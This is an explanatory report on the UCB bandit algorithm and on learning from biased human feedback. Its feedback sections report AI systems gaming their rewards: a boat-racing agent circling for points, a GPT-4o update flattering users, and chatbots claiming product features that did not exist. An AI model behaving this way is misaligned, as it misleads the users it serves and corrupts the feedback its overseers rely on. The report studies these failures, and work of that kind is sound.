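# The UCB bandit algorithm and learning from noisy human feedback

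## What is a bandit problem, and what changes when a person gives the reward?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner, which here is always an algorithm, repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and after each choice receives a reward that depends partly on chance. It starts with no information about which option has the highest average reward and can learn only by choosing. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine, because the learner is like a gambler choosing among machines that look alike but pay out differently. William R. Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where a rigid plan can keep patients on the worse drug long after results begin to suggest that the other is better. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and adverts. One of the best-known is the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm, which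 favours options that have given high rewards and options it has tried only a few times.

In these applications the reward is usually something a computer can record, such as a click or a sale. Learning is harder when the reward is a person's opinion, because people may misjudge things, give feedback out of politeness, or give none. This report explains the standard problem first because these complications only make sense in comparison with it.

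### Arms, gaps and regret

The options are called *arms*, and choosing one is a *pull*. The learner makes one pull per round. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, bases the basic model on three assumptions. First, the learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. Second, each arm has its own fixed probability distribution of rewards, and every pull draws from it independently. Third, rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the learner needs to find out each arm's mean reward, which is its average reward over a very long run of pulls.

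Suppose a writing assistant can draft an email reply in three styles: A is short and direct, B is formal, and C is chatty. A draft that truly satisfies the user earns a reward of 1, and any other draft earns 0. After each draft, the user presses "good" or "bad". For now, we assume the press is always accurate.

| Style | Satisfies the user | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% of the time | 0 |
| B | 50% of the time | 0.2 |
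| C | 40% of the time | 0.3 |

An arm's *gap* is the best arm's mean reward minus that arm's mean reward. The assistant has access only to the presses, not to this table.

Total reward is a poor yardstick for the assistant's performance, because some problems simply pay more than others. Satisfying the user half the time would be excellent if the best style managed 51%, and it is mediocre here. Researchers therefore compare the learner with an ideal player who pulls the best arm in every round, and call the shortfall *regret*. Slivkins writes it, after T rounds, as

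R(T) = μ\* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ\* is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(a₁), μ(a₂) and so on are the mean rewards of the arms pulled in rounds 1, 2 and onwards. In other words, every pull adds that arm's gap to the bill: nothing for style A, 0.2 for B, 0.3 for C. The formula uses means and ignores luck, so a chatty draft that happens to please still costs 0.3. Counting the rewards as they actually fell would change little: Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, put the difference at no more than the order of √T.

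An assistant that chooses styles at random loses an average of (0 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.167, satisfying replies per round. It loses about 167 in 1,000 rounds and 1,667 in 10,000. The regret grows linearly with the number of rounds because the assistant never improves.

The goal is *sublinear regret*, meaning that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round, R(T)/T, goes to zero. If regret grew as √T, for example, it would be about 32 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, and the average loss per round would fall from 0.032 to 0.001. A learner with sublinear regret may keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

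### Why the best average so far can mislead

Trying each style once and from then on using whichever has the best average so far can go badly wrong. Computer scientists call this obvious plan the greedy strategy.

Suppose the first draft in style A fails, which happens 30% of the time, and at least one of the other two styles succeeds on its first try. Both of the others fail with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.7. Style A now has an average of 0, and any style that has succeeded once keeps an average above 0, however many failures follow, so the assistant never tries style A again. The probability of this is at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because other unlucky sequences can also make the assistant abandon style A. From then on, the expected reward in every round is at least 0.2 lower than style A's, which is worse than choosing at random.

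Foster and Rakhlin give a simpler version. One arm always pays ½. The other pays 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is higher by ¼. After one pull of each, there is a ¼ chance that the better arm has paid 0, in which case the greedy learner stays on the worse arm for good. They attribute this failure to the learner seeing only the reward of the arm it pulled. If it saw every arm's reward in every round, further rewards would correct the better arm's average, and the greedy plan would work. To get that information, the writing assistant would have to ask the user to read and judge three drafts of every email.

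*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes settings with very many arms where greedy choice does well, because having so many arms provides some exploration. If dozens of arms are nearly as good as the best, abandoning a few after unlucky rewards hardly matters. With only three styles, greedy choice lacks this advantage. The paper also gives an example in which greedy choice misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01, yet loses nothing after the first pulls with probability 0.81, so testing such a system once or twice would probably not reveal the problem.

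So the learner has to balance *exploration*, which is pulling an arm to learn more about it, against *exploitation*, which is pulling the arm that looks best so far. A crude way to do both is to try each style N times and then commit to the winner. In the example, this trial adds 0.5 × N to the regret, since each set of three drafts includes one in style B and one in style C. That regret is 5 satisfying replies when N is 10 and 50 when N is 100, but a shorter trial has a larger risk of picking the wrong style for all the remaining rounds. Slivkins shows that with a well-chosen N, regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, which is sublinear. The trial is still wasteful because it spends as many pulls on a style that keeps failing as on one that might be the best. UCB improves on it by using the results so far to decide which arms to explore.

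### From the arm to the button

So far, we have assumed that the press was accurate. When it might not be, we need to distinguish the *true reward*, which is how good the outcome really was for the person, from the *feedback*, which is what the person reports. The learner may see only the feedback, but regret is still measured in true reward, since a user gains nothing from pressing "good" on a bad email.

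*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this distinction. In its model, every situation has a true reward and an observed reward, and a "corruption function" turns the true reward into the observed one. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring highly but losing every race. The paper's setting is broader than a bandit problem because the agent's choices also change the situation it faces next, but the same distinction applies to bandits.

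When the reward comes from a person, it helps to split the path from choice to feedback into steps:

arm → outcome → judgement → report

The assistant drafts a reply in some style. The user sends it, and it gets the desired answer or it doesn't. The user forms an opinion of the draft, and then presses a button, or doesn't bother. Between arm and outcome there is chance but no error: a style that works 70% of the time fails 30% of the time, and bandit theory already allows for that. Errors enter at the later steps. (Call the person who gives the feedback the *trainer*; the literature also says rater, annotator, evaluator, teacher or user.)

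People's ratings can differ from the actual outcome because people often give them before the outcome is known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 participants in a staged online shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot. Some participants used a chatbot that had learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. They rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average before finding out whether their purchase met the requirement, and 2.65 afterwards. The researchers also scored each participant's result as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a purchase that missed the requirement, and up to 1 for one that met it at the lowest price. The average score for this group was −0.16, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing.

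The remaining participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Its immediate rating was almost the same, 3.69, but its average result was 0.43. If the two chatbots are treated as two arms, the immediate ratings are too close to separate them and, if anything, favour the one with the worse average result. The writing assistant would probably face a milder version of this problem, because in Liang and colleagues' experiments, training on immediate ratings encouraged chatbots to claim features that the products lacked, which widened the gap between rating and result.

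OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem outside the laboratory. An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, and that user feedback had likely amplified it because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The ratings may well have been sincere, since people liked being agreed with. Such ratings can still be useful, because in OpenAI's experience a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

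The feedback a person reports may not reflect their judgement of the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart reactions that users can attach to messages from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. Users often left a heart to end a conversation warmly, so it could mean "goodbye" rather than "good answer". When the researchers trained a model partly to attract hearts, the heaviest weighting they tried raised the rate of hearts by 28% in a live test, but the model's helpfulness score fell. Models trained with too much weight on hearts repeated sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!" Hearts do carry some information, since a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. But this is only a correlation,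 and coming back is only a proxy for having been well served.

### Noise and bias

Feedback can contain *noise*, which is error that averages out over many reports, and *bias*, which is error that does not.

Noise slows the learner down, but more data averages it out. Suppose the user scores drafts out of ten, and one draft is truly worth 7. The user's mood adds or subtracts 2 points with equal chance, so each score is either 5 or 9. The average of 100 such scores typically misses 7 by about 0.2, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.02.

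To see the effect of bias, suppose that in the button example the chatty style C opens every draft with a compliment to the user. The user presses "good" after every style C draft that satisfies and, because of the compliment, after 60% of those that don't. Style C then gets "good" at a rate of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, above style A's unbiased rate of 0.70. More data makes the problem worse because it strengthens the learner's evidence for the wrong style. An assistant that settles on style C gets about 60 more "good" presses per 1,000 rounds than one that settles on style A, but gives 300 fewer satisfying replies.

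If the user accidentally hits the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the draft, the rates of "good" become 0.66 for style A, 0.50 for B and 0.42 for C. This is bias by the definition above, even though each slip is random, because the averages for A and C settle on the wrong numbers. The bias is fairly harmless, since the order of the styles stays the same and a learner needs only the order to find the best arm. However, the difference between A and B shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, which makes it harder to detect.

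Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction. They point out that most reinforcement-learning methods can cope with a noisy reward, and that the harder problem is an observed reward that is a biased estimate of the true one. They also don't assume that the error is small. In the boat race, the observed reward was high exactly where the true reward was lowest, so allowing for an error of a few per cent would not have been enough.

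### The forms feedback takes

A trainer may give a score, such as the 1-to-5 satisfaction rating in Liang and colleagues' shop. Products in real use more often give the trainer a button, and someone has to decide what it means when the trainer doesn't press it. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as 0, so they treated a contented user who pressed nothing the same as an annoyed one.

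The trainer may also give feedback by comparing arms. OpenAI collects preferences between answers shown side by side when it tests an update, and Han and colleagues trained their measure of helpfulness on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. A comparison doesn't give either arm a score. If the user prefers the draft in style A to the one in style C, the assistant learns which was better, but not whether either was good.

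## How does UCB choose an arm, and why does it lose so little?

UCB scores each arm by adding a *confidence bonus* to its average reward so far, then pulls the arm with the highest score. The bonus, which the greedy strategy lacks, is larger for arms with fewer pulls.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1985, but their score was hard to compute because it depended on an arm's entire sequence of rewards. In 1995 Agrawal found scores that can be computed from the arm's total reward alone. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer presented a simple variant, UCB1, which later papers usually call UCB. They also proved an upper bound on its regret that holds after any number of rounds, whereas earlier guarantees applied only as the number of rounds grew towards infinity.

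### From Hoeffding's inequality to the bonus

UCB1 starts by pulling each arm once. After t rounds, it gives an arm with n pulls and an average reward of x̄ the index

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is the confidence bonus. Four times as many pulls halve it. It also grows with t, but very slowly: between round 100 and round 10,000, the bonus of an arm that gets no pulls rises by only 41%.

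The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls below the mean by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), and the same limit applies to exceeding the mean by ε or more. The inequality holds for any reward distribution in this range, so the learner only needs to know that the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

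To turn this into a bonus, we choose an acceptable probability of error and solve for ε. Auer and colleagues chose t⁻⁴, which is one in 100 million at round 100:

e^(−2nε²) = t⁻⁴, so 2nε² = 4 ln t, so ε = √(2 ln t / n)

An arm's average plus this bonus is therefore very likely to exceed the arm's true mean, which is why the sum is called an "upper confidence bound".

The proof needs such a small probability of error because it has to cover many possible numbers of pulls. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of rewards fixed in advance, but UCB1 uses an arm's past rewards to decide whether to pull it again. An arm with bad early luck gets fewer pulls, so the number of pulls and the average reward depend on each other. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the inequality therefore can't be applied directly. Auer and colleagues instead check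 every number of pulls that each arm could have had by round t. Comparing two arms this way produces up to t² combinations, and their error probabilities add up to very little if each is at most t⁻⁴.

### One choice by hand

Suppose the writing assistant has produced 100 drafts, and the user's presses are accurate. Since 2 ln 100 is about 9.21, the bonus for style A is √(9.21 / 60), or 0.39. The bonuses for the other two styles are calculated the same way.

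| Style | Pulls | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 60 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| B (formal) | 25 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| C (chatty) | 15 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.18 |

UCB1 chooses style C for the next draft, even though C has the worst average. This is sensible because the evidence against C is still limited. Only 6 of its 15 drafts satisfied the user, but a style that satisfies 70% of the time would do that badly or worse with a probability of about 1.5%. One more draft in style C loses an average of 0.3 satisfying replies, while wrongly giving up on the best style would lower the expected number of satisfying replies in every later round, and there may be thousands of rounds.

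The extra attention doesn't last if the results stay poor. If the next chatty draft fails, style C's index drops to 1.135, just ahead of style B's 1.128, so UCB1 tries style C once more. A second failure lowers style C's index to 1.09, so UCB1 tries style B next.

All three indices are above 1, but no style can satisfy the user more than 100% of the time, so this early the indices are useless as estimates of what each style might achieve. Only their order matters, and it depends on the size of the bonus. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, use a bonus half as large in their simulations. With that bonus, the indices would be 0.90, 0.82 and 0.79, and the assistant would write in style A. UCB1 is therefore cautious for a UCB algorithm, and it chooses style C here largely because its bonus is larger.

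### Why optimism works

UCB1 chooses arms as if each were as good as the data allow. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) traces this principle, called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, to Lai and Robbins.

Optimism works because a learner pulls the arms it overrates, and the lower-than-expected rewards correct its estimates. If it underrates an arm, it stops pulling it and never gets the data to correct the mistake. UCB1 adds a bonus to every arm's average, which makes underestimates very rare but overestimates much more common.

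Suppose the first drafts in styles A and C fail and the first in style B succeeds. The greedy strategy would then keep choosing style B. UCB1 also chooses style B at first, but the bonuses of the other two styles soon grow large enough for it to try them again. Even if every further draft in style B succeeded, UCB1 would return to style A by the ninth draft.

### Why worse arms get few pulls

Since only pulls of worse arms add to the regret, it is enough to limit how many of them there are.

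Take style B, with a mean of 0.50 against style A's 0.70. UCB1 can pull style B only if its index is at least as high as style A's. That requires at least one of the following:

- Style A has been so unlucky that its average plus its bonus is no higher than its true mean, 0.70.
- Style B has been so lucky that its average exceeds its true mean, 0.50, by at least its bonus.
- Style B's bonus is more than half the gap, so more than 0.10.

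To see why, suppose that none of these is true. Then style A's index is above 0.70. Style B's average is less than 0.50 plus its bonus, so its index is less than 0.50 plus twice its bonus, which is at most 0.70. Style A therefore has the higher index, so UCB1 does not pull style B. *A UCB Bandit Algorithm for General ML-Based Estimators* (2026) relies on the same three conditions for estimates from a machine-learning model.

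When UCB pulls style B, it is usually because B's bonus is large, and each pull shrinks that bonus. After n pulls of B, the bonus is at most √(2 ln T / n) in any of the T rounds. Once n reaches 8 ln T / gap², the bonus is at most half the gap, so a large bonus can cause no more than 8 ln T / gap² pulls of B.

That leaves the pulls caused by bad luck for style A or good luck for style B. For any particular pair of pull counts, each has a probability of at most t⁻⁴. There are at most t² pairs, so the total for round t is at most 2t⁻². These numbers shrink so fast that their sum over all rounds, however many there are, is at most π²/3, or about 3.3. Adding 1 for rounding gives the limit that Auer and colleagues proved:

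expected pulls of a worse arm ≤ 8 ln T / gap² + 1 + π²/3

For style B over 10,000 rounds, ln T is 9.21 and the gap is 0.2, so the main term is 73.7 / 0.04, or about 1,840 pulls. For style C it is about 820. Multiplying each term by its gap and adding the constants gives an expected regret of at most 616 satisfying replies, compared with 1,667 for choosing at random. Over a million rounds, the limit rises only to 923, while random choice loses about 167,000.

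The gap is squared in the limit on pulls but not in the limit on regret, because each pull of a slightly worse arm loses little reward. If style B satisfied the user 69% of the time, the limit would be more than 700,000 pulls, far more than the 10,000 rounds available. But even 10,000 pulls of that style would lose only 100 satisfying replies. Chen and colleagues use this to limit the regret without knowing the gaps. Arms with gaps below some threshold add at most the threshold times T to the regret, and the formula limits the regret from the other arms. With the best choice of threshold, regret grows no faster than about √(K × T × ln T) for K arms. They prove this for rewards with bell-shaped noise and a slightly different bonus, but the same steps work for UCB1. No algorithm can achieve a better growth rate in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factor. This growth rate is also slower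 than the T^(2/3) that Slivkins gives for committing to one arm after a fixed trial.

### How loose the limit is

In practice, UCB1 would use style B far fewer than 1,840 times. We can estimate the number roughly by assuming that every average equals its true mean. UCB1 always pulls the arm with the highest index, which keeps the three indices nearly equal. After 10,000 rounds, that means about 9,535 pulls for style A, 310 for B and 155 for C. The regret is then about 109, less than a fifth of the proved limit.

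The proof allows for so many pulls of style B because it covers the case where style A looks as bad as its bonus permits and style B looks as good as its bonus permits. In that case, UCB1 is certain to choose style A over style B only once style B's bonus has shrunk to half the gap. In a typical round, both averages are close to their means, and UCB1 chooses style A over style B once style B's bonus has shrunk to a little more than the gap. Halving a bonus takes four times as many pulls, which explains most of the difference.

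The bonus is also larger than necessary. Garivier and Cappé prove that with a bonus about half as large, the main term of the limit falls from 8 ln T / gap² to ln T / (2 × gap²), which is 115 pulls for style B. Their proof adds a small term to the bonus, and the limit also includes terms that grow more slowly than ln T.

All these figures are averages over many imagined runs, but a user with one assistant gets only one. Garivier and Cappé point out that the regret is usually small but occasionally very large, because the best arm can start badly while a worse one starts well, and the learner may take a long time to notice the mistake. They ran each simulation 50,000 times because 1,000 runs made the riskier algorithms look better than they were.

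A simpler rule sometimes does better than UCB. It pulls the arm with the best average most of the time and a random arm with a small probability. If this probability stays at 10%, regret grows linearly, and in the example the random pulls alone would lose about 16,700 satisfying replies in a million rounds. Auer and colleagues therefore tested a version whose probability falls over time. When well tuned, it beat their UCB variants in almost every simulation. But the right setting depended on the problem, and performance fell quickly with poor tuning. Its guarantee also requires knowing a lower limit on the gap. UCB1 requires no tuning or knowledge of the gaps.

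### What no algorithm can avoid

Some exploration is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins proved that any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem must pull each worse arm at least about

ln T / D

times when T is large, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arm's reward distribution and the best arm's. This divergence measures how quickly data from one distribution make the other implausible. For yes/no rewards with means p and q, it is

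d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For styles B and A, d(0.5, 0.7) is 0.087, which gives about 106 pulls of B at T = 10,000. Style C is easier to tell apart from A, so it needs about 48. Together, these pulls lose about 35 satisfying replies compared with always using style A.

The limit exists because the assistant can't know which world it is in. In one world style B satisfies the user 50% of the time, and in another 71%, which would make it the best style. An assistant that hardly ever tried style B would do very well in the first world, but in the second it would often fail to notice that style B was better, and its regret would grow linearly. To do well in both, it has to write enough drafts in style B to tell the worlds apart. The Lai–Robbins limit applies to very long runs, so an algorithm's regret can stay below it for a while, as Garivier and Cappé saw in simulations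 of up to 20,000 rounds.

Their algorithm, KL-UCB, reaches the Lai–Robbins limit for yes/no rewards. It replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the divergence itself, and an arm's index is the largest q for which

n × d(x̄, q) ≤ ln t

This index is the highest mean that the data haven't made too implausible. After the 100 drafts in the example, the indices are about 0.85 for style A, 0.79 for B and 0.77 for C. All three are possible success rates. The assistant writes in style A because it has the highest index.

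KL-UCB improves on UCB most when success rates are close to 0 or 1, because yes/no rewards vary less there than they do near 50%, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this. For rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the worse arm needs about 22.5 × ln T pulls under KL-UCB, compared with 50 × ln T under the UCB with the smaller bonus. For styles A and B, the worse arm needs 11.5 × ln T pulls compared with 12.5 × ln T, so the assistant would gain little from using KL-UCB.

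In Garivier and Cappé's simulations, KL-UCB was the only method that always beat basic UCB, but it was not always the best. UCB-Tuned did far better when rewards could range from 0 to 10 but varied much less than that range allows. UCB-Tuned, which Auer and colleagues devised in 2002, adjusts each arm's bonus to its estimated variance, but they could not prove a limit on its regret. *UCB-min* (2026) combines UCB1 with UCB-V, a variance-based method with a proven regret limit. The combined method limits the expected pulls of each worse arm to the sum of the two methods' limits.

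### Rewards on other scales

UCB1's bonus assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The version of Hoeffding's inequality in *Generic Outlier Detection in Multi-Armed Bandit* (2020) implies that rewards with a range of width R need a bonus R times as large. If a user rates drafts from 1 to 5, the range is 4 and the bonus becomes 4√(2 ln t / n). Dividing every score by the range and keeping the original bonus has the same effect.

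Assuming a range that is too narrow or too wide causes problems. If a programmer feeds 1-to-5 ratings into UCB1 without rescaling, Hoeffding's limit on the probability that a bound fails rises from t⁻⁴ to t^(−1/4). At round 100, that is 32% instead of one in 100 million, and the regret proof no longer works. If the programmer allows for scores from 0 to 100 but the user only gives scores between 60 and 80, the bonus is five times as large as it needs to be. The limit on pulls of a worse arm is 25 times as high as necessary, because it grows with the square of the range. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) lists the known range as the first assumption in its proof for UCB1.

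### Sharing information between arms

UCB1 treats arms as unrelated, so a draft in one style provides no information about another. This wastes data when styles share features. Suppose the developers add style D, which is both short and chatty. UCB1 has to learn about D from scratch, although the assistant already has data on short drafts and on chatty ones.

Linear UCB describes each arm by a list of numbers, x, and assumes that the arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights for every arm. The example could use three weights: a starting value for a long, formal draft, a change for making it short, and a change for making it chatty. Based on the averages after 100 drafts, the starting value is 0.52, shortness adds 0.18 and chattiness subtracts 0.12. Style D is both short and chatty, so its estimate is 0.58 before the assistant has written any drafts in that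 style.

Style D also needs a bonus. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, gives it as

α √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x)

where α sets the overall level of caution and V is a matrix that adds up the features of every arm pulled so far. The expression is small when past pulls have covered the arm's features well. If every arm has a feature of its own and shares none, it reduces to about α/√n, which has the same form as UCB1's bonus. In the example, leaving out a small term that keeps V invertible, style D gets the same bonus as an arm with about eight pulls.

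Krishnamurthy shows that one short argument covers UCB1, variance-based versions and linear UCB with a fixed set of arms. If all the confidence bounds hold and an arm's bonus shrinks as the learner pulls it, the learner must eventually stop choosing a worse arm.

The saving depends on the weighted sum being accurate. For example, a short, chatty draft might read as flippant and satisfy the user only 30% of the time, and then no choice of weights would fit all four styles. Krishnamurthy notes that in such cases the regret of standard linear methods can grow linearly. Some versions keep regret logarithmic if the model's error for each arm is less than half that arm's gap.

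In a *contextual bandit*, the best arm depends on information that the learner sees before each choice, such as who is reading. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) introduced LinUCB, a well-known version of linear UCB. Its simplest form keeps separate weights for each article, so a click improves predictions about that article for other readers, but not predictions about other articles.

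Another way to share information is to start with beliefs about how the arms' rewards relate to one another. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2013), in *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, found that good starting beliefs greatly speed up a UCB-type algorithm, even over short runs. Bad starting beliefs can make it do much worse than it would with no strong beliefs.

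### Thompson sampling

The best-known alternative to UCB is Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and gets pulled again.

If all success rates are treated as equally likely at the start, then after the 100 drafts in the example, the distribution for style A centres on about 0.69 and is fairly narrow. The distribution for style C centres on 0.41 and is twice as wide. Thompson sampling would choose style A roughly nine times in ten and style B in most of the other cases. UCB1 would always choose style C, because it uses no randomness once it has the data. When feedback arrives late, UCB1 keeps choosing the same style until new presses come in, while Thompson sampling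 continues to vary the style.

According to *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014), academics largely ignored Thompson sampling for decades, although Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn had adopted it by 2014. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved that it matches the Lai–Robbins limit for yes/no rewards, settling a question open since 1933. The method is closely related to UCB, and researchers have used the analysis of UCB to prove guarantees for it. Switching from UCB to Thompson sampling does not protect against misleading feedback, since both learn from the same presses.

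### What the proof assumes about the feedback

UCB1's guarantee depends on five assumptions, and a human trainer can break any of them.

The proof requires each arm's average score to stay fixed. It combines a style's early and late scores into one average, which is a poor estimate of the style's current average if the user becomes stricter or tires of chatty emails.

Errors in the rewards must average out, but Auer and colleagues don't require the rewards to be independent, as the basic bandit model does. They require only that the expected value of an arm's next reward equal the arm's mean, whatever its earlier rewards were. The rewards of different arms may also be related, so an easy email that would suit all three styles does no harm. But a user who presses "good" because the last press was "good" breaks the condition.

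The range of the scores must be known to set the right size for the bonus. A rating scale with fixed ends provides this range. A preference between two drafts has no score, so it needs a different version of UCB.

UCB requires that an arm's score not depend on the other arms. If a formal draft in style B seems better when it follows a chatty one, style B has no single mean for its average score to approach.

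Finally, the feedback must equal the true reward on average. The proof uses only the numbers the learner receives, so it limits only the regret measured in feedback. Suppose again that style C opens with a compliment and gets "good" 76% of the time, compared with 70% for style A. UCB1 then treats style C as the best arm, and the formula that normally limits pulls of bad styles limits style A to about 31,000 pulls in a million rounds. The user loses at least 290,000 satisfying replies, far more than the 167,000 lost by choosing at random.

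## How do people actually give feedback, and how is it modelled?

UCB's guarantee requires each arm's average score to stay fixed, whatever the learner has pulled before. Human ratings often break this condition because people judge a performance partly by comparing it with the last one they saw. The same performance looks better after a poor one and worse after a good one, which psychologists call a *contrast effect*.

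### The same performance, rated differently

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, ran six randomized trials with 900 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker watched two videos of a program playing an Atari game and rated each performance from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The second video showed the player being studied, usually a mediocre one with roughly half the best attainable score. Only the first video differed between groups. It showed a beginner in the low condition, an expert in the high condition, and another mediocre player in the control condition. The researchers hid the game score and used the control group's rating of its first video as the undistorted rating.

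In three of the trials, each using a different game (Pong, Beam Rider or Breakout), people who had just seen the beginner rated the mediocre player higher than the control group did, and people who had just seen the expert rated it lower. The control ratings came from a first video and the others from a second, but viewing order alone can't explain shifts in opposite directions.

The other three trials varied the Pong experiment. When the score was visible, seeing a beginner still raised the next rating, but the drop after seeing an expert was no longer statistically significant. The contrast effect also appeared with a somewhat better target player, but not with one nearly as good as the expert. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that viewers could hardly tell that player from the expert.

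The paper also reports that contrast effects can cut a learner's performance by up to 98%, based on simulations without any people. The researchers trained programs on four Atari games, where the reward is normally the points scored. To imitate a person becoming stricter, a simulated trainer multiplied each reward by a factor that started at 1 and shrank as the program's best score rose. The factor shrank either linearly or exponentially, and it changed at every new high score, every two million steps, or only once, halfway through training. The table gives the average score near the end of training for these six versions.

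| Game | No damping | Linear damping, one change | Worst of the six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | −20.3 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 3.4 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 121.9 |

The 98% loss occurred in Breakout. The mildest damping did no harm, and in Beam Rider the score doubled. The researchers chose the damping formulas themselves rather than fitting them to the workers' ratings, so 98% is not an estimate of the damage a real trainer would do.

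### Trainers fade, guide and flatter

Trainers also change how often they respond. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues ran a learning chat program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, from May to October 2000. Cobot could suggest topics, introduce people or start a word game, and users could reward or punish what it did. In five months, 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions.

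Cobot's average reward fell over this period, although it was learning what its most enthusiastic trainers wanted. One of them loved a word game called a roll call, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for that user with a probability of 0.99. Meanwhile, the user gave less and less feedback. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the decline: people tired of actions once the novelty wore off, and satisfied people saw no need to keep saying so. When satisfied users go silent, a learner that counts silence as zero reward would lower its estimate of an arm they like.

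Feedback doesn't always fade. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Participants gave more feedback per action as the session went on, and some said they had realized the feedback was working. Unlike Cobot's trainers, who could leave whenever they liked, Sophie's had a single session and earned up to $10 depending on how well the robot baked.

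Sophie's trainers also used rewards to give hints. The instructions described the signal as feedback, but 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. That reward only made sense as a suggestion to pick the object up, but a learning algorithm credits it to whatever the robot did last. A user of the writing assistant would be doing the same thing by pressing "good" on a formal draft to encourage the assistant to try something shorter.

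People also tend to reward more than they punish. On average, 69.8% of the rewards from Sophie's trainers were positive, and most trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was still doing badly. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) examined 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs cleared fewer than ten lines a game, and their trainers still gave them mostly positive reward.

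This generosity seriously harms a learner that plans ahead. If walking in a circle earns a little praise on each lap, circling forever earns more than reaching the goal, because reaching it ends the task. Knox and Stone took models of 19 trainers' rewards and gave them to a learner that valued distant rewards as highly as immediate ones. With all 19, the learner performed as badly as possible. A bandit learner can't have this problem, because its choices don't lead it into new situations. If the user raises every style's average by the same amount, the styles and their UCB indices stay in the same order.

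Generous feedback can still slow a bandit learner. If the user presses "good" after half of the drafts that fail, the rates of "good" for styles A, B and C rise from 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.70. The gap between A and B halves, so the main term in UCB1's upper bound on pulls of B quadruples. A designer cannot simply subtract a standard amount of generosity, because trainers adapt to the learner. In another of Knox and Stone's experiments, most people who trained far-sighted learners gave mainly negative reward. One trainer of a slightly less far-sighted learner said that only the punishment key seemed to work.

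### How often labellers disagree

People often disagree when they judge the same thing. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three studies from 2020 to 2022 in which people compared answers from language models. Annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree 50% of the time.

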